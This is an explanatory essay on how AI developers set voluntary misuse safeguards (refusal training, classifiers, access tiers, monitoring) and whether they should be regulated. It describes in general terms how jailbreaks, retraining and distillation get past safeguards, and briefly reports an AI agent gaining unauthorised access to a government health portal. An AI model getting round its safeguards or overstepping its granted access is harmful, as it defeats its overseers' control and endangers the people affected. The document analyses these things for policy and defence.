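# Voluntary safeguards against AI misuse: how developers set them, why they are hard to make reliable, and whether they should stay voluntary

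## What developer safeguards are and who decides on them

Companies that build large AI models limit what people can do with them. For example, a chatbot will explain how a vaccine works but not how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a coding assistant will repair a program but not write software for extortion. These limits are mostly chosen by the company that built the model. It also builds the systems that enforce them, decides which customers may exceed them, and can change them from one month to the next.

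People disagree about whether companies should remain free to set their own safeguards. Supporters say developers know their own models best and can adjust safeguards faster than any regulator. Critics say that deciding who may use a powerful hacking tool is a national security decision, yet companies can make it without outside approval. Many cybersecurity professionals complain that the limits hinder them more than they hinder attackers. These arguments all depend on how the safeguards work in practice.

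### Misuse, jailbreaks and uplift

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it is a separate problem, and some of its remedies are different. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, focuses its misuse work on hacking and on chemical and biological capabilities because the harm there could be so large.

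A safeguard, or guardrail, is a measure that a developer takes to stop misuse of a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes measures that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a model, measures that deny dangerous users access to it, and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time. The third kind matters because people keep looking for ways past a safeguard long after the model's release.

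A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the American developer about a model it had released that June, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the company had blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behaviour. A universal one unlocks a wide range of them, though researchers disagree on how wide the range must be. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, so the practical question is how much effort they take.

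Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. Programmers who want to repair a software flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both have to find it first. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that data on pathogens lets a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

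Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools already available. It depends partly on when the model gives its answer. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same answer today would provide no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw.

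### The layers, followed through two requests

Developers stack several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them, an approach known as defence in depth. Two requests show what each layer can do. In the first, a user uploads a web application's code and asks the model to look for security holes. The user may own the application or want to break into it, and the wording could be identical in both cases. In the second, a user asks for ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

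A developer can start before training a model, by removing dangerous material from the training data. Dual use limits how much they can remove, because taking out everything an attacker might want would also ruin the model for medicine and security work. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers currently rely more on measures they apply later.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer collects sample requests, writes the answers it wants, including refusals, and trains the model to imitate them. Then people compare the model's answers, or another AI system compares them against written principles, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. A model trained this way will ordinarily refuse to write ransomware but will help with a code review. The training can also make the model refuse ordinary medical questions. According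 to the Frontier Model Forum, its deeper weakness is that it changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Someone who can retrain the model may undo the refusal training with a few dozen examples.

For that reason, developers add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that examine requests or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. The developer can instruct a general language model to do this or train a dedicated one, which costs more to build but less to run. A probe is cheaper still, and looks for warning patterns in the main model's internal calculations as it answers. Many of these systems give a score, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts.

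Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to sort security requests into four groups. Some uses are prohibited and some are benign, while the dual-use requests in between count as either high-risk or low-risk. Ransomware is prohibited, and the company intends to block every request for it. The code review is harder to classify. If other widely available models could find the flaw, the request counts as low-risk, and Anthropic expects many such requests to go through but still blocks a large fraction. If only a top expert would normally find the flaw, the request counts as high-risk and the company aims to block it. The user may well not know which kind of flaw the code contains when making the request.

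Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the company's apps by default pass it to a less capable model, tell the user, and label the answer. The user with the web application will probably get a review from the weaker model, while the user who wants ransomware will face a second set of safeguards. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

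Developers use account checks to learn who is making a request and with what permission, since the request itself leaves this out. In late November 2026 OpenAI offered access for security work at a standard level and at two levels that required approval, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The standard level covers ordinary code review and patching. Blue is for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins, and Red is for authorised attacks on a client's systems and controlled research into new flaws. How much approval reduces refusals depends on the model. GPT-6 Sol refuses less with Blue, while GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red. No level permits criminal use of ransomware, and some safeguards stay on even for Red customers.

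According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's trusted-access programme go through a government ID check, and from September 2026 they also had to sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect such measures to prevent all misuse. Anthropic went further and split one model into two products. It says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and that Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

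Developers monitor use after the fact to find patterns that no single request reveals. If an account that asked for one code review asks for forty more over the next two weeks, each for a different company's software, the requests together look more suspicious than any one of them. The developer must keep the data to notice this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storing conversations because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately discards it will miss such misuse. Automated systems do most of the checking. People review some of what these systems flag, which is slower and raises its own privacy problems.

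When monitoring finds suspected misuse, the developer can end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Repeated attempts to obtain ransomware, for example, clearly justify a ban. A ban does little, however, unless identity checks stop the user from opening a new account. Bans can also hit the wrong people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, warns that enforcement against suspicious users can hinder beneficial safety research.

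The layers' combined effect is hard to calculate because they are unlikely to fail independently. A request worded innocently enough to pass the model may also pass the classifier. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three layers may therefore pass all three more often than the once in a thousand tries that independence would imply. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards in combination as well as singly, because parts that work in isolation can fail when combined.

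Most of these safeguards also depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and alter. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that in July 2026 the most capable models were all closed, but quite good open ones existed. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computer faces no account checks or bans, can leave out the classifiers, and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

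### What the company decides

A developer's most basic choice is which harms to guard against. Nearly all published company policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on other harms. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, Nvidia unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere child sexual exploitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention. A company can also add a category that outsiders do not regard as misuse. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a measure that made it less effective on requests about building frontier language models, and did not tell the users affected. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that, after an outcry, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison wanted the category removed, but Anthropic kept a narrow version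 of it.

Next comes the level of capability at which stronger protection starts. The excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, show how differently companies define it for biological and similar weapons. These were the definitions in December 2025:

| Company | Help from the model that triggers stronger safeguards |
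|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables a novice to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
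| Microsoft | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one |

The baseline matters as much as the wording. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable AI since then does not make a new model look safer. Anthropic's proposed scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks measures uplift against the tools available at the time of assessment, including other companies' models, so the measured uplift falls as those tools improve. Both methods are defensible, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

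The same label can also mean different things at different companies. In the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, a "High" rating at OpenAI means the model needs safeguards and security controls, while at Meta it means the company does not release the model.

Developers also choose how wide to make the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests they block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The harmless requests blocked are false positives. When attackers are rare, the margin mainly affects innocent users. Suppose, hypothetically, that one security request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this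 would frustrate users, because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. It later narrowed the margin for biology, and says the new boundary blocks many fewer harmless requests than the one at launch.

The company also decides who gets fewer restrictions. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Another body could check the first two, which are matters of fact, but risk and the ability to strengthen cybersecurity are judgements, and a hospital's security team and a freelance researcher might fare quite differently on them.

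Developers also decide how long to keep data, although large customers have some say. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic designates the models whose capabilities call for extra safeguards and by default keeps conversations with them for at least 30 days. The rule took effect with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and applied even to organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult, and by September Anthropic had worked out an alternative with more than a hundred of them that allows the data to be kept in storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, Anthropic exempts eligible customers from retention, but it reserves the right to change or withdraw the exemption.

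Finally, the company decides when to hold back or withdraw a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve published policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. Some withdrawals are product decisions. OpenAI, for example, set 1 February 2027 as the date for removing one of its specialised security models from its developer interface. Governments can also force a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all users.

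### How the arrangement arose

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to test their systems before release. The same year, METR proposed that developers publish policies tying safeguards to capabilities, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, records that the government had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the international summit it was hosting the following week.

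At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies turned that encouragement into a joint pledge to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025. These documents are usually called frontier safety frameworks. Their central promise is that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will apply certain safeguards and will not go ahead until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The company writes both the condition and the promise, and usually judges for itself whether it has met them. The evidence on whether companies have kept such promises is mixed.

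### Voluntary by degrees

Since then, some of these promises have become legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But the passage METR quotes on capability thresholds refers to those "used by the large frontier developer", which leaves the developer to define them. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can use to meet their duties under the EU AI Act, goes a little further. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but each company still decides what its tiers are.

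"Voluntary" can mean that a company is free to have no safeguards policy, free to drop one it has announced, or free only to decide how demanding its policy is. California has removed much of the first two freedoms for large developers and left most of the third. A developer that sets a high capability threshold, publishes it and keeps to it meets California's requirement on thresholds just as well as one that sets a low threshold.

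## The case for leaving safeguards to developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that leaves safety largely to the companies. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary.

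Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had defended self-policing two weeks earlier. They were answering a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, which is why much of what they said concerns models that act harmfully on their own rather than people who misuse them. But Huang argued more generally that companies can solve safety problems themselves and that new laws are unnecessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He said a company that notices its product is unsafe should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg also wants more independent evaluators, but as a voluntary practice.

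Both men run companies that new rules could slow down. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also thinks companies should control their own risks. Trump opposes a slowdown because China might pull ahead, but that would be a reason to avoid restrictions even if companies set their safeguards badly. The case therefore has to rest on its arguments, whose premises a sceptic can examine without trusting the people who make them.

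### Knowledge and speed

A developer sees what people ask its model, which accounts the requests come from, and what users try after a refusal. Whoever sets a classifier's blocking threshold needs this information to set it well. They have to know how security professionals phrase a request, how attackers phrase the same one, and how often each occurs.

A Frontier Model Forum report on cyber risk advises developers to describe concrete attacks, including the attacker, the flaw, the sequence of steps and the likely damage. They then look for the steps where attackers usually get stuck, because a model's help would matter most there. Developers also have to revise these descriptions as attackers change their methods. An outside expert could write the first version, but only the developer can check it against live traffic.

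Developers' knowledge supports leaving safeguards to them only if it can't be shared, and some of it already is. Many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, according to Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Raw traffic is harder to hand over because it contains customers' code and documents. Each developer also sees only its own traffic. If an attacker plans a break-in with one company's model and writes the code with another's, neither company sees the whole job, and neither half may look alarming. Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to let them tune safeguards for particular models, but a weaker reason to let them judge how much danger the public faces.

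Supporters add that a developer can change a classifier in days while a rule takes years. The claim about classifiers is plausible, because the developer controls the computers they run on and needs nobody else's approval to change them. Australia illustrates how slow rulemaking can be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a government health-statistics portal. The prime minister disclosed this on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His government then moved quickly by government standards, announcing mandatory protections for companies with the most advanced models on 10 November. But the announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies it covers, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

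The comparison applies only to a law that prescribes the classifier itself. Under such a law, attackers could keep using a new jailbreak until the government changed the law. But legislators can instead require a result, such as passing an outside test, and let the developer adjust the classifier as often as it likes. Australia's plan is closer to this approach, since it would require companies to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and respond to updated standards. The need for speed is therefore a good objection only to detailed technical rules. Speed also carries a risk, because a developer that can change a safeguard overnight can weaken it.

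### Customers, courts and reputation

Zuckerberg's main argument is that customers will reject agents that don't follow instructions, which gives developers "a strong natural incentive" to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its users intend. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also expects trust to become one of the main differences between companies' models. His example is Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to wait. That is Meta's account of its own motives, and companies' wider record of making sacrifices for safety is mixed.

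Customers have less reason to demand safeguards against misuse than against misalignment, because a model that writes ransomware on request does what its user wanted and harms someone else. Honest customers may even push for weaker safeguards, because false positives block their legitimate requests. A defender of leaving safeguards to developers could reply that banks and hospitals buy AI services and are also targets for ransomware, so they have reason to avoid a company whose model helps their attackers. That gives developers some reason to protect their reputations, but only when the public learns which model an attacker used.

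Courts and insurers are more promising, because they can make a developer pay for harm to strangers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "labs face significant liability if their models cause harm". A developer that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to spend on safeguards, and an insurer has a reason to inspect them before offering cover. This works only if victims can trace the harm to a particular model, persuade a court that the developer is responsible, and collect the money.

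The last condition fails for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year that misuse of its model will cause $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk at a cost of $200 million a year would leave society $300 million a year better off on average, but the company $100 million worse off. Liability therefore does more to prevent ordinary fraud and break-ins than the catastrophes that developers' safety frameworks mainly address. Liability is also binding law, so anyone who relies on it accepts some legal constraint and objects only to constraints that apply before the harm.

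### Methods that are still changing

Another argument is that nobody yet knows how to write a good rule. Much of the evidence is in the Forum's cyber report, although the Forum does not use it there to oppose regulation. Several member companies' frameworks define the danger as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, but these words have no agreed meaning, so developers have to use their own judgement. Developers have also not settled how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold, how to translate test results into risk, or how to count a little help given to many novices.

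Legislators would have to choose a measure to trigger the law's requirements, and each option has a flaw. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. Direct estimates of risk address what matters, but they are unreliable. Most developers use capability tests, which are a compromise between the two, but models improve until they can complete every task. Meserole reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to do so on CyBench, a widely used set of hacking problems. If a law relied on CyBench scores, regulators could no longer use them to distinguish Mythos from a more dangerous successor.

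Developers have moved towards two common thresholds without anyone forcing them to. One is whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it can complete an attack without human help. Supporters can fairly point to this as a benefit of leaving companies free to experiment. But large differences remain. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if a moderately skilled person can use it to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta lists harmful outcomes, one of which is a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. A model could cross Amazon's threshold without being able to carry out such a break-in.

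The immaturity of these methods is an argument against regulation only if a law would lock developers into one method. Regulators can revise technical standards, and California's law leaves large developers to define their own thresholds. Immaturity is also a problem for the case for voluntary safeguards. If nobody can say what "significant" uplift means, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has set its threshold well, and the Forum acknowledges that this subjectivity may make companies hard to compare.

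### Sharing findings without compulsion

Leaving safeguards to developers is easier to defend if competitors warn one another, since no developer sees another's traffic. Before companies had a formal arrangement, the Frontier Model Forum helped them notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, describes a formal agreement signed by all its members. In 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

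The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all tied to safety and security. Suppose OpenAI found a jailbreak that also worked on Google's model and chose to share it. Google could test its own model against the jailbreak, create training examples to close the gap, and watch for accounts that tried it. It could not use the information to make its product more attractive in other ways. The Forum also designed the agreement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, so that competitors could speak candidly.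 It describes the agreement as voluntary and mentions no duty to share.

Most public information about how members have used the information-sharing agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements across member firms. Neither account gives the number of findings shared, the time it took to pass them on, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped.

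In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation is relevant to misuse because the copy can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. But according to an anonymous source, US officials estimate that copying also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Companies would cooperate against it for that reason alone, so their cooperation is weaker evidence that a company will promptly report a jailbreak that embarrasses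 only itself.

The Forum's best argument against compulsion is that it could reduce information sharing. Companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or giving competitors an advantage, so the Forum warns against any system in which joining a sharing group exposes them to a duty to report to regulators. It does not reject reporting duties altogether, since it treats formal reports of serious incidents and voluntary sharing of near misses as separate tools that can be used together.

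Meserole made a similar argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security on 4 June 2026. He said that state-linked groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in cyber operations, and that relatively unskilled criminals had sold AI-generated ransomware. He urged policymakers to improve existing channels, calling this "faster and more effective" than creating new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share, and on when the government might have to disclose information they volunteer.

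Meserole said that he would not advocate specific policies, so his testimony is not a case against binding rules, and part of it helps the case for them. He argued that the hacking abilities of recent models should have surprised nobody, citing a forecast from early 2025. Researchers had predicted that the best score on a software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at that time, and Mythos later reached 93%. Regulators could have used the same forecast, which weakens the claim that AI changes too unpredictably for them to keep up.

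Voluntary coordination also depends on the law allowing it and enough companies taking part. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to shut out competitors. xAI signed the White House accord but was not among the Forum's six members. The Forum plans to try sharing with nonmember developers.

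### Partial supporters

Anthropic and OpenAI accept only part of the case. Both defend the safeguards they designed, but they and Google originally wanted a standards body under federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, and says the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

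OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details of the plan come from anonymous sources. The companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would operate without government oversight and set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The plan is based on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokerage firms, although FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards, and its first evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models.

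OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council. Even the signatories of the White House accord, including Meta and Nvidia, accepted that it might one day "make sense to codify these steps" in law.

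## The case that company discretion leaves national-security gaps

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws that the software's own makers did not know about, reportedly in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before attackers had anything similar. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026) accepts that limiting the release was reasonable, but finds it alarming that governments had to rely on a company's goodwill for that decision.

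The argument is that company discretion would leave gaps even if every developer were competent and honest. Each developer would bear only part of the loss from an attack made with its model. It would know less than intelligence agencies about who is planning such attacks, and it could lose business by protecting its model more heavily than competitors protect theirs. The government would also depend on decisions that it could not inspect.

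Critics often compare AI with other dangerous technologies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, objects that companies decide for themselves "how much protection is enough", a choice that the United States does not leave to firms handling nuclear material or deadly pathogens. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, adds that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. The comparison is imperfect. A reactor has one main purpose and few operators, while millions of people use the same AI model for ordinary work, so strict controls on a model burden the public more than strict controls on plutonium do.

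### Who bears the loss

If criminals use a chatbot to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity, meaning that a company can calculate its own interests correctly and still spend too little. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes severe misuse among the costs that AI companies may leave to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the incentive to prevent harm is weaker still when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

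An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a company can spend s million dollars on safeguards against one kind of serious attack. With no spending, the probability of the attack is p0. Each extra million removes roughly a fixed share, k, of the remaining risk, so the probability falls to p0 · exp(−ks). If the attack would cost the company L million dollars, its total expected cost is:

s + p0 · exp(−ks) · L

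The company should keep spending as long as another million reduces its expected loss by more than a million. It should stop when k · p0 · exp(−ks) · L = 1. Its best spending is therefore ln(k · p0 · L) / k, and the remaining risk is 1/(kL).

Let p0 be 0.5 and k be 0.1, so that the attack is as likely as not without safeguards and each million dollars spent on them removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. The attack would cost the company $500 million and society as a whole, including the company, $50 billion. The table shows what happens when the spender counts only the company's loss, counts all of society's, or uses a figure ten times too low or too high.

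| Loss the spender counts | Spending on safeguards | Remaining risk | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the company's own) | $32 million | 2% | $1,032 million |
| $5 billion (a tenth of society's) | $55 million | 0.2% | $155 million |
| $50 billion (all of society's) | $78 million | 0.02% | $88 million |
| $500 billion (ten times society's) | $101 million | 0.002% | $102 million |

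Left to itself, the company spends about 40% of the ideal amount but leaves 100 times the ideal risk, so someone looking only at its safety budget could easily underestimate the problem. The company stops there because spending another $1 million would reduce its own expected losses by only about $950,000, even though it would reduce society's by about $95 million.

The calculation follows a standard approach to security budgets, the Gordon–Loeb model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version that counts losses to other organisations and individuals as well as the company's own. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company deciding how widely to use capable AI. The paper multiplies the company's loss by 1 + e, where e represents the harm to outsiders, and finds that the company may use more AI than is best for society. The company in that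 paper uses AI and suffers a breach, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI model could make the same error, since it collects the revenue and shares the losses with outsiders.

The size of the gap depends on the invented figures. If society's loss were twice the company's, the company would leave only twice the ideal risk. The formula also assumes that an attacker who fails with one model gives up. If the attacker can get the same help from a less protected model, society gains less from the company's spending.

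The formula also omits the burden on honest users. If every dollar spent on safeguards cost users another dollar in blocked work, the best spending would fall only from $78 million to $71 million. Each dollar would have to cost users $99 before the company's choice of $32 million became the best one. A more serious objection is that the formula assumes spending always lowers the risk, when some safeguards could raise it by stopping defenders from repairing flaws.

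### Making companies bear more of the loss

People who want companies to keep their discretion could also use the table to support their case. Raising the company's loss from $500 million to $5 billion removes most of the excess cost to society, even though the company still bears only a tenth of the harm. The law might therefore do a lot of good by making developers pay more when misuse causes harm, without telling them which requests to block.

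*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies legal liability, insurance requirements, compulsory disclosure and damage to a company's reputation as pressures that could have this effect. The paper is about companies that use AI agents, and it predicts that when they pay almost nothing for failures, their spending on checking the agents falls towards the minimum. Similarly, in the invented example, a company that expected to lose less than $20 million from an attack would spend nothing on preventing it.

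Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose, and *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, suggests that a catastrophically dangerous model might bankrupt even the biggest companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers insurance as a solution. An insurer charges for the risk in advance, so the company pays a little every year towards a disaster it could never afford. However, a company has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay, so the state has to require it. In the invented example, full cover would lead the company to spend the ideal $78 million, but only if the insurer could judge its safeguards and lower the premium as they improved.

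The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) argues that the September accord could have legal force even though it is voluntary, because the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public commitment. Audit reports would also help courts tell recklessness from a true accident. Legal risk gives companies more reason to keep their promises, but a company that promised very little would have little to fear from the Commission.

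Most of these pressures depend on the law. The externality argument therefore supports some legal pressure on developers, but it does not settle whether the law should prescribe safeguards or charge companies for the harm.

Officials could also misjudge the loss. In the table, overestimating it tenfold wastes $14 million and underestimating it tenfold costs society $67 million, but either mistake is much cheaper than leaving the decision to the company. The example assumes that officials can only get the amount of spending wrong, when they could also choose the wrong measure. The US action that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The formula doesn't include the loss to honest users, all of whom lose access to the model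 during a shutdown like that.

### What companies do not know

Even a company that wanted to minimise society's losses would need to know which dangers are most serious. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile group has almost everything it needs for an attack but lacks help with one technical step. A developer should then watch for requests for help with that step above all others, but it cannot know this unless the agency tells it.

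Zelikow and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a company's product is safe and working out what enemies could do with the most advanced AI. An enemy might retrain an existing model or build a new one with military or criminal data. To anticipate this, someone has to deliberately develop models that can do terrible harm and use them to design defences, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. Companies have little reason to do this work because it probably won't be profitable, and they lack the classified information it requires. The essay concludes that governments must take responsibility for it.

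*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), published in November by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, makes a similar argument. It calls the risks of AI "a public problem in private hands", because companies have most of the technical knowledge while the government has the duty to protect the country. The government also has expertise in cyber, nuclear and biological threats that companies can't replace. Since early 2024, for instance, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to assess its models for nuclear risks.

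That partnership also shows that a government can fill gaps in a company's knowledge without taking over its decisions. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that US and British government testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. The intelligence gap is therefore mainly an argument for closer cooperation. It supports government control only where officials cannot share what they know, or where a company does too little in response to a warning.

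### Pressure from competitors

Egan and colleagues expect safety commitments to become harder to keep. A promise to guard against a dangerous capability requires little of a company while no model has that capability. Once a model does, the company may have to pay for heavier safeguards or delay a release while its competitors go ahead. Egan and colleagues already see signs of strain in some companies' conduct, such as Google's late publication of safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

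*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a theory of why a company that fears disaster might still release a dangerous model. Suppose two companies are each ready to release one. The first release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $10 billion, whoever caused it. A company that releases first therefore faces an expected loss of $100 million. If it waits, its competitor releases instead and it faces the same expected loss, so only the revenue from being first affects its decision.

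The paper concerns artificial general intelligence that acts against human interests, but its reasoning also applies to misuse if attackers could use either company's model. The reasoning depends on a disaster hurting both companies equally. If investigators traced an attack to one company's model, that company would probably suffer more than its competitor, so it would have some reason to wait.

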